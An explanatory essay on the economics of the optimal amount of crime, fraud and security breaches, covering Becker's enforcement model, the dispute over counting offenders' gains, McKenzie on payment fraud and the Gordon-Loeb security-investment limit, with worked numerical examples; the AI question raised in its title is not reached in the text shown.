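# The optimal amount of crime and security breaches, and whether the reasoning applies to AI

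## Why would anyone accept some crime or some security breaches?

In economics, the optimal amount of crime is the level that minimizes the total of the harm from crime and the cost of preventing it. Economists usually place that level above zero. In their textbook *Law & Economics*, Cooter and Ulen admit that the phrase sounds odd, but they use it to help work out which acts the state should punish and how severely. Companies reason similarly about payment fraud and computer security breaches. Whether this reasoning applies to advanced AI depends on assumptions that don't need examining for shoplifting, because a single AI failure might rule out a second attempt.

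People might accept some crime because preventing it is also costly. The economist David Friedman writes in an encyclopedia entry for Econlib that theft makes a society poorer, but that spending $100 to prevent a $10 theft is an even bigger waste. He would spend more on catching and punishing thieves only as long as each extra dollar reduces the net cost of theft by more than a dollar.

### A shop and its guards

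Suppose a shop suffers 100 thefts a year and loses $100 each time. Each guard the owner hires costs $1,500 a year and halves the remaining thefts.

| Guards | Thefts left | Loss from theft | Cost of guards | Total cost | Theft prevented by the last guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | – |
| 1 | 50 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $6,500 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 25 | $2,500 | $3,000 | $5,500 | $2,500 |
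| 3 | 12.5 | $1,250 | $4,500 | $5,750 | $1,250 |

The owner does best with two guards and 25 thefts. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of prevention, which here is always a guard's wage of $1,500. Marginal benefit, shown in the last column, is the harm that unit prevents, and it shrinks with every guard because there is less theft left to stop. The second guard prevents $2,500 of theft for $1,500. The third prevents only $1,250, so hiring him leaves the owner $250 worse off. The first guard stops thefts at $30 each, the second at $60 and the third at $120, which is more than the $100 the owner loses from a theft.

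Cooter and Ulen describe the same pattern for a whole society. Officials use the easy measures first, so cutting crime by one more percentage point is cheap after a 5 percent reduction and expensive after a 95 percent reduction. In the shop example, driving thefts below one a year would take seven guards, at a total cost of $10,578, which is more than the owner would lose by hiring nobody.

An interior optimum is a best choice that lies between no prevention and complete prevention. It changes with the cost of guards and the cost of each theft. If guards cost $3,000, the owner should hire one and accept 50 thefts. If instead each theft cost $10,000, he should hire nine, and would then see about one theft every five years. The best choice can also lie at one extreme, which is called a corner solution. At $6,000 a guard, even the first guard costs more than he saves, so the owner should hire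 none. If someone invented a $2,000 lock that stopped every theft, the best number of thefts would be zero. Whether some crime should remain therefore depends on what prevention costs and how well it works.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *residual risk* as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". At the shop's chosen level of prevention, the residual risk is 25 thefts, or $2,500 a year.

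### Rare losses, and losses that fall on someone else

Unlike the shop owner, who can count his thefts, a company that fears one large computer breach works with the expected loss, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. A $5 million breach with a 2 percent chance of happening this year has an expected loss of $100,000. A security measure that halves that chance is worth up to $50,000 a year. Stigler (1974) makes the same calculation for the offender in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, where a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts, as a first approximation, to an expected punishment of $100. In models of security investment, the best budget is often well below the expected loss, and a much-quoted ceiling is about 37 percent of that loss.

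Multiplying in this way treats very different situations as equal. A shop that loses $10,000 every year has the same expected loss as a shop with a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 million. A risk-neutral owner, who cares only about the average outcome, would pay the same to remove either problem. Many owners would pay more to remove the second, because a million-dollar loss could close the business. Economists often assume risk-neutrality anyway because it simplifies the calculation. In a law-and-economics reference text on FindLaw, social welfare under this assumption equals what people gain from their acts, minus the harm they cause and the cost of enforcing the law.

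The shop is also unusual because one person pays for both the thefts and the guards, whereas often different people do. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides, and crime prevention creates many of them. Cooter and Ulen imagine a householder named Yvonne who wants to protect her home against burglars. Visible bars on her windows may send the burglar next door, which helps Yvonne but not the neighbourhood as a whole. A precaution that a burglar cannot see until he is inside, such as a lock on an interior door, also protects the neighbours because it makes burglary less profitable in general. Cooter and Ulen conclude that the state should encourage hidden precautions but need not encourage visible ones.

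Some manufacturers and managers of premises create opportunities for crime through their products and buildings but do not bear the cost of the crimes that follow. Roman and Farrell, writing in the series *Crime Prevention Studies*, propose treating such crime as a form of pollution. Suppose that customers, whose data the thieves would take, would bear $3 million of the cost of the $5 million breach. The company then counts only its own $2 million, so halving the risk is worth $20,000 to it but $50,000 to the company and its customers combined. Even though it calculates correctly, the company will choose less protection than its customers would.

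### Three claims that people confuse

Someone who says there will always be some crime could mean that crime is unavoidable, that preventing all of it costs too much, or that some offences do more good than harm. Each claim needs different evidence, and the argument for an optimal amount of crime depends on the claim about cost.

Stigler gives a reason to doubt that crime is strictly unavoidable. He writes that with enough police officers the state could identify almost every speeding car, and he thinks the hunt for the culprits in celebrated cases suggests that "few crimes of sane men could escape detection". Detection comes after the offence, so this doesn't show that a state could prevent all crime. It does show that the amount of crime in a society depends partly on how much it is willing to spend on enforcement.

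Stigler explains that enforcement is incomplete because it is costly, and he counts more than salaries. An agency could easily catch most guilty people if nobody minded how often it charged and convicted innocent ones. Wrongful convictions are therefore part of the cost of enforcement, and they also weaken deterrence, because a person who may end up in prison either way has less reason to obey the law. If we count harm to innocent people, lost privacy and lost convenience, preventing the last few offences looks far more costly than the police budget alone would suggest.

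The claim that some offences do more good than harm is much more contentious. Cooter and Ulen use the stock example of a hiker lost in the wilderness who breaks into an empty cabin and steals food to stay alive. Most people would count his survival as a gain to society but would refuse to count a rapist's pleasure as one. Economists who follow the standard model subtract the offender's gain from the victim's loss in every case. If a thief breaks a $100 car window to take a $75 radio, the victim loses $175, the thief gains $75, and the net loss is $100. Stigler objected, asking what evidence there is that society places any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime.

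Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, reviews the dispute since then and argues that the gains should be counted, because who is an offender depends on the law. People who break an unjust law in civil disobedience are offenders only because the law gave the disputed right to somebody else. An economist who ignores their gains therefore assumes from the start that the law assigned that right correctly. This argument seems right for civil disobedience but much less relevant to shoplifting.

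The dispute matters less to the argument about cost than one might expect. Miceli reports that the prevailing view among economists is that leaving out offenders' gains only raises the best level of enforcement, possibly as far as complete deterrence. The table for the shop leaves out thieves' gains, and the owner still stops at two guards. If half the value of each theft counted as a gain to the thief, the net harm would be $50 a theft, and the cheapest choice for society would be one guard and 50 thefts. Someone who thinks thieves' gains should count for nothing can insist on two guards rather than one and still agree that the best number of thefts is above zero.

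### What "optimal" means

"Optimal" here means cheapest overall. The 25 remaining thefts are still illegal, the police may still arrest the thieves, and the owner still loses $2,500. He would gladly prevent more thefts if doing so cost less than the thefts themselves. He stops hiring when it no longer does, without choosing which thefts to let through.

Economists caused some of the confusion themselves. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article that set out the standard model, Becker (1974) asks "how many offenses should be permitted", and remarks that this is a strange way to put the question. "Permitted" suggests a licence to offend, but Becker chooses the spending and punishments that minimise the total loss, and counts every remaining offence as part of that loss.

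A person can also accept the cost calculation but deny that it should determine punishment. Cooter and Ulen contrast their approach with retributivism, the view that the law should punish wrongdoers in proportion to the wrong, whether or not doing so lowers the total cost. A retributivist could agree that a third guard is a poor investment and still insist that every thief the police catch deserves punishment.

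### The optimal amount of fraud

The best-known popular version of the idea comes from payments. Patrick McKenzie's *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022) discusses purchases made with stolen card details, which he roughly estimates cost the world $10 to $20 billion a year. In the United States, the loss usually passes from the cardholder to the bank that issued the card, then to the payment processor, and then to the business that made the sale, which absorbs it as a business cost, like rent and salaries. That business therefore has to decide how much fraud to tolerate. McKenzie imagines a new director of fraud proposing a target of zero, which he considers as silly as a marketing director proposing to spend nothing on marketing.

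In his account, the cost of preventing fraud is the sales lost when honest customers give up, rather than a guard's wage. A shop could demand a billing address, refuse guest checkouts, telephone every new buyer, or insist on meeting buyers in person. Each of these stops some fraud but also loses some sales. A seller of trainers who investigated every buyer as carefully as a firm investigates a new accountant would almost never lose a pair to a fraudster, but would sell very few.

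This explains why businesses differ so much in the fraud they tolerate. McKenzie observes that sellers of software and streaming, whose profit margins often exceed 90 percent, accept far more of it than sellers of games consoles. Some invented numbers make the gap plain. Take a doubtful $100 order for software that costs $10 to supply. An honest buyer brings in $90 of profit and a fraudster costs $10, so the seller gains on average by accepting the order unless the chance of fraud is above 90 percent. For a console that costs $90 to supply the figures swap places, and the seller should refuse once the chance of fraud passes 10 percent. (Both figures leave out the fees and trouble that come with a disputed payment.)

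McKenzie extends the argument to benefits fraud and tax evasion, and says that society should accept some of each. He sees a difficulty with identity theft, where the externality arises again because firms can "spend other people's risk budgets" for their own advantage, and he thinks regulators have a role there. He writes from industry experience and gives no measurements of how many sales firms lose to a given fraud check, so the essay supports the general argument better than it supports any particular level of fraud. He doesn't treat the remaining fraud as harmless. In another essay in his newsletter, *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, he warns that fraud will destroy a careless firm and also says that its optimal amount is not zero.

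### What the reasoning takes for granted

Card fraud and shoplifting suit this reasoning because they have several properties that other dangers may lack. First, each loss is finite, so a shop owner can weigh a $100 loss against a guard's wage. If a loss had no upper limit, any reduction in its probability would be worth any price, and the comparison would no longer help the owner decide how much to spend.

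The losses are also numerous and independent. With 100 thefts a year, the average is a fairly good guide to what the owner will lose, but he can learn little about his own lifetime from an average over events that happen once a century. Independence means that one theft does not lead to the next. If a thief copied the stockroom key and passed it around, the year's thefts would come together and the average would be a poor guide. Becker states this assumption explicitly when he says that one term in his formula for the total loss holds if there are "a fairly large number of independent offenses".

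The losses can also be repaired. The owner restocks the shelf, the bank refunds the cardholder, and both are still in business the next year with much the same choices as before.

Finally, the owner can observe the rate of theft and adjust to it. He hires a guard, counts what goes missing, and learns that the guard halves the thefts. If he has guessed wrong about how many guards he needs, he can hire another or let one go, and he loses a few more goods in the meantime.

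## How do economists work out how much crime to leave unprevented?

A state has more to count than the shop owner did. It pays for police, trials and prisons, and much of the benefit is deterrence, because catching some offenders persuades other people not to offend. Economists usually use the model in Becker's 1968 article, in which the state minimizes the total loss to society by choosing how many offenders to catch and how harshly to punish them.

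### The three parts of the loss

Becker writes the loss as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

where O is the number of offences, p is the probability that an offence ends in a conviction, and f is the punishment. He illustrates the size of the costs with a presidential commission's estimates for the United States.

| Term | What it measures | Estimate for 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| D(O) | Harm from offences, minus offenders' gains | $14.9 billion |
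| C(p, O) | Police, prosecutors and courts | $3.2 billion |
| bpfO | Carrying out punishments | $1.0 billion |

The estimates fit the terms only loosely. More than half of the $14.9 billion is spending on illegal goods and services, mainly gambling, and the cost of a murder includes only the victim's lost earnings. The $1.0 billion leaves out what prisoners lose from being in prison.

In the last term, Becker measures f in money, so a prison sentence that an offender would pay $10,000 to avoid counts as $10,000. The number b converts the offender's cost into society's cost. For a fine, b is about zero, because the money the offender loses goes to someone else. For prison, b is above one, because the offender suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards. If that $10,000 sentence costs taxpayers another $5,000, b is 1.5 and each conviction costs society $15,000. With 1,000 offences and a 20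 percent chance of conviction, the state punishes 200 people at a total cost of $3 million.

The state influences O indirectly, through p and f. Becker assumes that a person offends if he expects to do better that way than by spending his time and money on something else, so raising p or f makes offending less attractive and lowers O.

### Finding the smallest loss

If the state cared only about deterrence, Becker says, it could raise the probability of conviction, p, close to 1, set the punishment, f, above anything an offender might gain, and reduce crime almost as much as it liked. But a higher p requires more police and more trials. If the punishment is prison, a higher f also means longer sentences for those who are not deterred. Even when p and f are fairly low, the costs of raising them might exceed the harm that further deterrence would prevent.

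To find the best levels, Becker considers what happens if the state relaxes slightly and lets one more offence occur. If it does so by softening the punishment, the loss is smallest when

D′ + C′ = −bpf(1 − 1/ε_f)

On the left side, D′ is the net damage from one more offence and C′ is what the police and courts spend on it. The right side is the saving on punishment. The elasticity ε_f is the percentage by which offences fall when f rises by 1 percent. If it is 0.5, cutting every sentence by 10 percent raises offences by 5 percent and lowers the total punishment bill by about 5 percent. The state should keep reducing sentences until that saving no longer covers the extra damage. If ε_f were above 1, harsher sentences would reduce both crime and the punishment bill, so the state would have no reason to stop raising them.

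The condition for the probability of conviction has one more term:

D′ + C′ + C_p/O_p = −bpf(1 − 1/ε_p)

Here ε_p is the elasticity for p, C_p is the cost of raising p slightly, and O_p is the resulting change in offences. Since O_p is negative, so is the ratio C_p/O_p, which represents the money the state saves on police and courts for each extra offence it allows by lowering p.

If catching and punishing people cost nothing, both conditions would reduce to D′ = 0. Becker concludes that if every offence also did more harm than good, the state should eliminate all of them.

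### A thousand potential offenders

Suppose 1,000 people each have one chance to commit an offence that does $1,500 of harm. Their possible gains are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, so 100 people would gain less than $100, another 100 between $100 and $200, and so on. The punishment is a $2,000 fine. Convicting offenders with probability p costs the state $5,000,000 × p², so doubling the probability quadruples the cost.

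If these people are risk-neutral, each offends when his gain is larger than the expected fine. At p = 0.30 the expected fine is $600, which deters the 600 people who would gain less than that.

| p | Offences | Harm | Enforcement cost | Total, ignoring gains | Offenders' gains | Total, counting gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
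| 0.10 | 800 | $1,200,000 | $50,000 | $1,250,000 | $480,000 | $770,000 |
| 0.20 | 600 | $900,000 | $200,000 | $1,100,000 | $420,000 | $680,000 |
| 0.30 | 400 | $600,000 | $450,000 | $1,050,000 | $320,000 | $730,000 |
| 0.40 | 200 | $300,000 | $800,000 | $1,100,000 | $180,000 | $920,000 |
| 0.50 | 0 | $0 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 | $0 | $1,250,000 |

If we ignore offenders' gains, the best p is 0.30, which leaves 400 offences unprevented. Each extra percentage point of p deters 20 people and prevents $30,000 of harm. Raising p from 0.29 to 0.30 is just worthwhile because it costs $29,500, but the next point costs $30,500, more than the harm it prevents. The last step, from 0.49 to 0.50, costs $49,500, or nearly $2,500 for each offence it prevents, so deterring everyone would make sense only if each offence did about that much harm.

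Becker's condition for p gives the same answer. Because the punishment is a fine, b is zero, and so is the right-hand side. At p = 0.30, allowing one more offence does $1,500 of harm and saves the state $1,500 in enforcement.

### What the dispute over gains changes

Counting offenders' gains lowers the best p to about 0.21 and leaves about 571 offences. Stigler began the dispute over whether to count these gains, and in this example counting them raises the optimal number of offences by 171.

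Becker counted criminals' gains partly to explain why punishments should have any limit, but Stigler thought the gains were unsuitable for this. He acknowledged that crime can have benefits, such as when theft reduces the state's welfare bill, but considered them too rare and too small to matter. Lewin and Trumbull (1990), in *The social value of crime?*, also questioned whether criminals' gains should count towards social welfare. They argued that calling an act "criminal" already expresses society's judgement of it.

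The case for counting offenders' gains is stronger for offences that most people don't consider wicked. Becker intended his model to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) describe a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to take it to a disposal site. The firm's gain from polluting is the transport cost it avoids. If transport costs $50,000 and the pollution would do $10,000 of harm, society is better off when the firm pollutes and pays for the damage.

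As with the shop, both sides leave some offences unprevented. Nobody gains more than $1,000 from an offence that does $1,500 of harm, so every offence makes society worse off even if the gains count in full. If enforcement were free, both sides would stop all 1,000 people, so the 400 or 571 offences remain only because stopping them costs too much.

Choosing the wrong side of the dispute would not be very expensive here either. If gains should not count but the state counts them and sets p at 0.21, the total loss is about $37,000, or 3.5 percent, higher than necessary.

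When some offenders gain more than their victims lose, the two sides disagree about which crimes to prevent, as well as how much enforcement to have. Suppose the harm in the example is $800 instead of $1,500, so that 200 of the 1,000 people would gain more than the harm they do. If enforcement were free, an economist who counts offenders' gains would let those 200 go ahead, while one who follows Stigler would stop everybody.

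### Stopping short of the ideal

Polinsky and Shavell show that, in a standard model with fines, the state should leave some underdeterrence, meaning more offences than would be ideal if enforcement were free. They count offenders' gains, so ideally people would offend only when they gain more than the harm they do.

In the version of the example with $800 of harm, the state reaches the ideal at p = 0.40, where the expected fine is also $800. If it lowers p to 0.39, twenty more people offend, each gaining between $780 and $800. The net loss is about $10 a person, or $200 altogether, while the state saves $39,500 on enforcement. Near the ideal, the extra offences do almost as much good as harm, so a small cut in enforcement causes little net loss.

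This argument depends on counting offenders' gains. Without them, the same cut costs the full $800 for each of the 20 extra offences, or $16,000. That is still less than the $39,500 saved, but it is no longer negligible, and if enforcement were cheaper, the state might do better to stop everyone. An economist who ignores the gains therefore has to check the actual costs rather than rely on the general argument.

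*Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) separates the cost of maintaining a given chance of detection, for example by testing the water in a lake, from the cost of prosecuting each polluter. A polluter adds only to the second cost, and the paper argues that his fine should cover it. If he does $10,000 of harm, has a 50 percent chance of being caught, and costs $3,000 to prosecute, the right fine is $23,000. His expected fine is then $11,500, which equals the harm plus the expected prosecution cost of $1,500. The paper also shows that if prosecutions are expensive enough, the best chance of detection is zero, a corner solution.

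### Fewer police and larger fines

The example's result depends heavily on the $2,000 limit on the fine. A risk-neutral person considers a 30 percent chance of a $2,000 fine and a 3 percent chance of a $20,000 fine equally bad, since the expected fine is $600 in both cases. But at the example's prices, the state spends $450,000 to maintain the 30 percent chance and only $4,500 to maintain the 3 percent chance. Becker saw that if offenders are risk-neutral, the state can always save money by catching fewer of them and punishing them more harshly. He suggested this explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders severely but convicted few of them.

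With a $20,000 fine, the state could even deter all 1,000 people with a p of only 0.05, at a cost of $12,500. The best number of offences would then be zero. The argument for leaving some crime therefore depends on there being a limit to how far the state can raise the punishment.

One reason is that offenders can't pay more than they own. If the 1,000 people own $2,000 each, a $20,000 fine deters them no more than a $2,000 fine does. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1998 US Justice Department report in which almost half of jail inmates had incomes below $600 a month just before their arrest. The state can add prison to the fine, but prison uses up resources, so Polinsky and Shavell recommend using the largest possible fine first.

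Becker counted only losses of income, and found that the case for rare, heavy punishments is stronger if offenders dislike risk. Polinsky and Shavell also count the burden of living with the risk of a ruinous fine, and find that the best fine is then generally below the maximum. Doubling a prison sentence might not make it twice as frightening, because the first months in jail may carry most of the stigma and people care less about years that are far away. If so, more people will offend when the state halves the chance of conviction and doubles the sentence. Becker reports early studies of seven serious crimes in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on offending than the size of the punishment. He also notes that juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems too harsh.

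Stigler objects that uniformly severe punishments give an offender no reason to choose a lesser crime. If the state cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, he "had just as well take $5,000". If it executes people for minor assaults, it has no harsher punishment left to deter them from murder. Stigler calls the incentive to choose the lesser crime marginal deterrence. Preserving it requires punishments that rise with the harm, so most of them must be below the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell point out that leaving enough room between the penalties for minor and serious offences might require the minor ones to be so light that they deter too few people.

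They give a related reason that applies even when nobody is choosing between crimes. A police officer at the roadside can catch litterers as well as speeding drivers, so the same patrol creates a chance of catching both. If that chance has to be high enough to deter dangerous drivers, a small fine is enough to deter litterers. The state gains nothing from an enormous littering fine, because it still can't reduce the patrols without allowing more dangerous driving.

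Polinsky and Shavell also work out how much wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. Suppose the state investigates innocent and guilty people with the same probability p, as with random breath tests. Let ε_A be the chance that it wrongly clears a guilty person it investigates, and ε_C the chance that it wrongly convicts an innocent one. A person then offends if his gain exceeds (1 − ε_A − ε_C)pf. In the original example with p = 0.30, if ε_A is 10 percent and ε_C is 5 percent, offending raises a person's expected fine by $510 instead of $600, so 490 people offend rather than 400.

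Such mistakes alone do not undermine the case for rare, heavy fines. The state can still lower p and raise f without changing the expected fine of either the innocent or the guilty. But everyone who obeys the law then faces a small chance of ruin, which matters if people dislike risk. Law-abiding people usually far outnumber offenders, so Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best fine could be much lower.

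Many people would also find such fines unfair. Polinsky and Shavell imagine that the state wants double parking to carry an expected fine of $10. With a $10,000 fine, it would need to catch only one offender in a thousand. If the public won't accept a fine above $100, the state has to catch one in ten.

These limits don't explain every low penalty. Polinsky and Shavell think that many fines could be much higher, such as parking fines below $50 and the modest penalties for underpaying tax. They cite an estimate that drunk driving carries an expected fine of $12.82 and an expected harm of $47.77, in 1986 dollars. The comparison leaves out lawsuits by victims, which also deter drunk drivers, but it supports their view that society should probably deter more in many areas. Their argument that some underdeterrence is best therefore doesn't show that the existing amount is right, and the returns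 from extra policing have to be measured separately.

### The objection to pricing crime

Becker argues that every punishment is a price, in reply to critics who object that a fine lets people buy offences the way they buy bread. Six months in jail for stealing a car is the price of stealing it, and a fine differs only in being measured in money instead of time. In a footnote he describes a cartoon of a police car with a sign that sets a fine of $5 for every mile over the speed limit and invites drivers to pick a speed they can afford.

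He adds that fines treat victims better than prison does, because a fine can compensate them, whereas prison makes them help pay for the guards. He accepts that this fails for crimes such as murder and rape, where no sum could make up for the harm, and would punish those in other ways.

The reply works as a defence of using fines rather than prison, but it doesn't answer a critic who cares about rights. Becker compares a rich man who buys a car with a poor man who steals one, and describes the purchase as a theft for which the buyer compensates the seller by paying a fine equal to the price. The critic will answer that the seller, unlike the victim of the theft, agreed to the exchange. On this view, a thief who pays full compensation has still wronged his victim, because he had no right to force the exchange.

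An economist can accept much of this. She can leave out the thief's gain, as Stigler would, put a very high value on the harm, and use prison so that nobody can pay to offend. In the example, leaving out the gains reduces the offences from 571 to 400, and a higher value on the harm would reduce them further. She still has to decide how many police to hire, and money spent catching thieves can't be spent on hospitals. A critic who refuses to weigh violations of rights against money has to make the same decision, but without a method.

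Economists also can't use the model to determine which acts violate someone's rights. Becker acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about this, such as over abortion, which some think should be freely available and others regard as murder. He assumes society has already agreed on each act's harm and benefit, and works out only what enforcement should follow.

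## How much should a firm spend on security, and how firm is the 37 percent limit?

Unlike a state fighting crime, a firm can rarely catch or punish the people who attack its computers, so it mostly spends money on making their attacks fail. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much a risk-neutral firm should spend. Under two assumptions about how well the spending works, they found that the firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of the expected loss. Other researchers have since found exceptions to this limit and a fairly general condition under which it holds.

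### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model covers a single period and one "information set", such as a customer list, a strategic plan or a website.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | What a breach costs the firm |
| t | Threat probability: the chance that somebody attacks |
| v | Vulnerability: the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more |
| L = tλ | Threat probability times loss |
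| vL | Expected loss before any new spending |
| z | New spending on security |
| S(z, v) | Breach probability function: the chance that an attack succeeds after spending z |

The company in the earlier example bears $2 million of the cost of a $5 million breach, and its customers bear the rest. If an attack is certain and half of such attacks succeed, then L is $2 million, v is 0.5, and the expected loss vL is $1 million. With only an even chance of an attack, both L and vL would be half as large.

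Gordon and Loeb let the firm reduce its vulnerability but not the threat, which leaves out attackers who respond to its defences. They make three assumptions about S:

- **A1.** If v is zero, S is zero whatever the firm spends.
- **A2.** If the firm spends nothing, S equals v.
- **A3.** S falls as z rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. With enough spending S gets as close to zero as the firm likes. S is also smooth, in the sense that its first and second derivatives with respect to z are continuous.

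A3 has two consequences. First, no finite amount of spending can make a vulnerable system perfectly secure, so the model always leaves some residual risk. Gordon and Loeb mention a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is invulnerable but also useless. Second, the first dollar spent has to reduce the risk of a breach, which means that new security has no fixed cost. Gordon and Loeb justify this by treating z as an addition to the firm's existing firewalls, software and staff.

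Spending z reduces the expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L, so the firm's net gain is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The gain is largest when

−S_z(z, v)L = 1

where S_z is the change in S from one more dollar of spending. The firm should therefore spend until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which is the rule the shop owner followed when he stopped at two guards. It follows at once that the firm should spend less than vL, because security can't save it more than it expects to lose. The 37 percent limit is a much stronger claim, and it depends on the shape of S.

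### Where the 37 percent comes from

Gordon and Loeb try two formulas for S. The exponential one, which they call class II, is

S = v^(αz+1)

where α measures how productive the spending is. If α is 0.00001 and v is 0.5, every $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, much as each guard halved the thefts from the shop.

| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
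| $0 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 25% | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $200,000 | 12.5% | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| $279,000 | 7.2% | $144,000 | $424,000 |
| $300,000 | 6.3% | $125,000 | $425,000 |
| $400,000 | 3.1% | $62,500 | $462,500 |

To find the best level exactly, write the formula as S = ve^(−kz), with k = α|ln v|. The next dollar then prevents kvLe^(−kz) of expected loss. Let m stand for kvL, which is the expected loss that the very first dollar prevents. If m is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending, and the best budget is zero. Otherwise the firm stops when me^(−kz) = 1, which gives

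z* = ln(m)/k

The expected loss, vL, equals m/k, so a firm should spend a fraction ln(m)/m of it. In the example, k is about 0.00000693 and m is 6.93, so the company should spend about $279,000, or 28 percent of its expected loss.

The share ln(m)/m is zero when m is 1, because security only just pays for itself, and small when m is very large, because a little money then removes almost all the risk. Its slope, (1 − ln m)/m², is zero when m equals e, or about 2.718. There the share reaches its maximum of 1/e, or 36.8 percent.

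After the best spending, the remaining expected loss is vL/m. When m equals e, this too is 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the original expected loss. A firm at the limit therefore spends 37 percent of its original expected loss on security and still expects to lose 37 percent to breaches, so its total cost falls by only about 26 percent.

Changing L in the example, while keeping v and α the same, shows how rarely a firm would be at the limit.

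| L | Expected loss before spending | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Chance that an attack still succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $125,000 | $0 | 0% | 50% |
| $784,000 | $392,000 | $144,000 | 36.8% | 18% |
| $2 million | $1 million | $279,000 | 28% | 7.2% |
| $20 million | $10 million | $612,000 | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| $200 million | $100 million | $944,000 | 0.9% | 0.07% |

Firms with more to lose spend more money but a smaller share, and they end up with far fewer breaches. All five firms keep within the 37 percent limit, yet the chance that an attack succeeds ranges from 50 percent to less than a tenth of a percent. The limit caps spending and does not tell a firm what level of breaches to tolerate. (Nor can the table go on for ever, since Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses.)

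The other formula, which they call class I, is a power function:

S = v/(αz + 1)^β

Here β is a second measure of productivity and is at least 1. The largest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β+1), which is 25 percent when β is 1 and rises towards 1/e as β grows, without reaching it. With β at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, including the initial expected loss, the company in the example should spend $216,000 and accept a 16 percent chance that an attack succeeds, more than twice the chance under the exponential formula.

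The limit is a share of the expected loss, vL, though people can misread it as a share of the value of the information. The $279,000 is 28 percent of the company's expected loss but only 14 percent of the $2 million that a breach would cost it. The limit also covers only new spending, on top of whatever the firm already pays for security.

### Why the most vulnerable systems may get little

Under the exponential formula, a firm's most vulnerable systems do not always warrant the most spending. With L at $2 million, the best spending is $279,000 when v is 0.5, about $607,000 when v is 0.9, and zero when v is 0.95.

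This is because each $100,000 spent multiplies the chance of a breach by v in this formula. When v is 0.5, the first $100,000 halves the chance and prevents $500,000 of expected loss. When v is 0.95, it lowers the chance only from 95 percent to about 90 percent, which prevents $95,000 of expected loss, less than the amount spent. Gordon and Loeb calculate that when L is $400,000, a firm should protect only information with a vulnerability between about 0.1 and 0.7, because less vulnerable information is already safe enough and more vulnerable information costs too much to protect.

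They illustrate the upper end with a company that wants to sell one of its divisions. So many employees and business contacts know about the plan that it is nearly public, and monitoring them all to keep it even mildly secret would cost too much. This example seems plausible, but it is less clear that highly vulnerable systems are usually so expensive to protect. A server with a default password, for instance, is very vulnerable and very cheap to fix.

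Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, criticizes the exponential formula on similar grounds. Under this formula, no amount of spending reduces the risk when v is exactly 1, and he doubts that any real threat behaves like this. Tanaka and Matsuura found some empirical support for the formula in a study of computer viruses spread by email, but they compared it only with the power formula. Willemson calls this evidence "rather remote" because a formula they did not test might fit much better.

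Under the power formula, the best amount to spend always rises with vulnerability once any spending is worthwhile. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gives a general condition for this, which is that an extra dollar must reduce the chance of a breach at least as much on a more vulnerable system as on a less vulnerable one. The exponential formula fails this condition when the vulnerability v is close to 1.

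A vulnerable system can also warrant less spending for the opposite reason, that a small investment removes most of the risk. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide that Gordon and Loeb wrote with Lei Zhou, describes an invented manufacturer that allocates its budget a million dollars at a time. The example assumes that the most vulnerable systems have the faults that are easiest to correct. Information worth $100 million gets $4 million of protection if its vulnerability is 60 percent, but only $3 million if it is 80 percent. The first $3 million reduces the expected loss on the more vulnerable information from $80 million to $1.25 million, and a fourth million would prevent only about $610,000 more.

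In both cases the firm has to know not only the vulnerability but also how much an extra dollar would reduce the expected loss, which is hard to estimate. Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple way to determine the probability of an attack or of its success, and the 2016 guide adds that there is no absolute procedure for finding out how productive new spending will be.

### Ways to exceed the limit

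In 2002 Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every function that satisfies A1 to A3. They knew that fixed costs could push optimal spending above it. Suppose the company in the example has no security staff and must pay $150,000 for a team before any other spending has an effect. It should then spend $429,000 in total, or 43 percent of its expected loss. The spending is still well worth it, because it reduces the company's total cost from $1 million to $574,000.

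Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples. Hausken considered other shapes for S, including a logistic curve, on which spending achieves little at first, then a great deal, then little again. This might describe a monitoring system that is nearly useless until it covers most of the network. The following invented figures show such a curve for a firm with an expected loss of $1 million.

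| Spending | Expected loss | Loss prevented by the last $100,000 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | – | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | $966,000 | $34,000 | $1,066,000 |
| $200,000 | $840,000 | $126,000 | $1,040,000 |
| $300,000 | $529,000 | $311,000 | $829,000 |
| $400,000 | $199,000 | $330,000 | $599,000 |
| $500,000 | $52,000 | $147,000 | $552,000 |
| $600,000 | $12,000 | $40,000 | $612,000 |

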